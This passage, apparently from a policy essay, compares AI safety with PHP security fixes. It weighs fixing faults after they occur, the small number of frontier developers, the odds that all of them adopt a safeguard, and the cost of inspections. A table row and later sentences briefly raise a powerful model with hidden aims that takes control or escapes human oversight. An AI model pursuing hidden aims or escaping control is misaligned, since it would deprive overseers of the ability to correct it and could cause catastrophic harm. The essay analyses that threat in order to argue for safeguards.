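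| A powerful model has hidden aims | Perhaps, if someone notices while people still control it | Not if it has already taken control |

AI has an advantage over PHP in the first two cases. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can change a filter without its customers having to install anything. When Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology filter in August, for example, users of its own services got the new version automatically. Millions of website owners had to install the PHP fix themselves or rely on their hosts to do it.

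But the developer has to notice the fault first. Anthropic's classifiers had a gap for eleven months before the company disclosed it. A correction may also be less exact than a software patch. Engineers could trace PHP's problem to the way it handled memory, whereas a developer that trains a model not to give one dangerous answer may find that a slightly different question still produces that answer.

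Repair for AI agents may be more like repair for PHP, because many different organisations run the MCP servers that agents rely on. MCP's insecure fallback method shows how hard it already is to remove a flaw from all of these servers.

Fixing problems after they occur is a reasonable approach where the first failure is likely to be small and visible. Slow adoption is less dangerous in such cases because an early accident can frighten the remaining developers into adopting safeguards before a worse one. For a pathogen or a model that has escaped human control, the first failure could be catastrophic, so safeguards have to be in place beforehand.

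### A handful of developers

The small number of frontier developers is an important advantage for AI. In the 2025 interview, Wiblin put the number of top players at maybe five, while the web has hundreds of millions of domains. The heads of five companies could meet to discuss a measure, whereas no campaign could persuade every website owner to adopt one.

The number of developers matters most when all of them have to adopt a safeguard. If each of five developers independently has a 90% chance of adopting it, the probability that all five do is 0.9^5, or 59%. With ten developers the probability is 35%, and with a hundred it is almost zero. Varian similarly concludes that a weakest-link system becomes less reliable as it gains members, because it is more likely to include one for which care is very expensive.

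Inspection is also practical on this scale. METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for its eleven-week investigation at Anthropic, so about a dozen people could do the same at five companies at once. Even if a proper inspection took ten times as many people, it would be a modest expense for the industry.

However, each holdout matters more when there are so few developers. One website in a million makes almost no difference to the safety of the web, but if one of five frontier developers holds out, it may have a fifth of the most powerful models, and persuading the other four does not remove the danger from those models. The leading developers also have different company cultures, and their closest followers are in more than one country, so no single customer, investor or government can put pressure on all of them.

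The group of developers that matters also grows over time. Perhaps only five companies can build a model with some dangerous ability at first, but others can do so months later, and open-weight models then make the ability available to anyone with suitable computers. An agreement among the five could control how the ability first reaches the public. After that, they would have to bring each new developer into the agreement before it caught up, or use the time before others catch up to build defences that work even against a model without safeguards.
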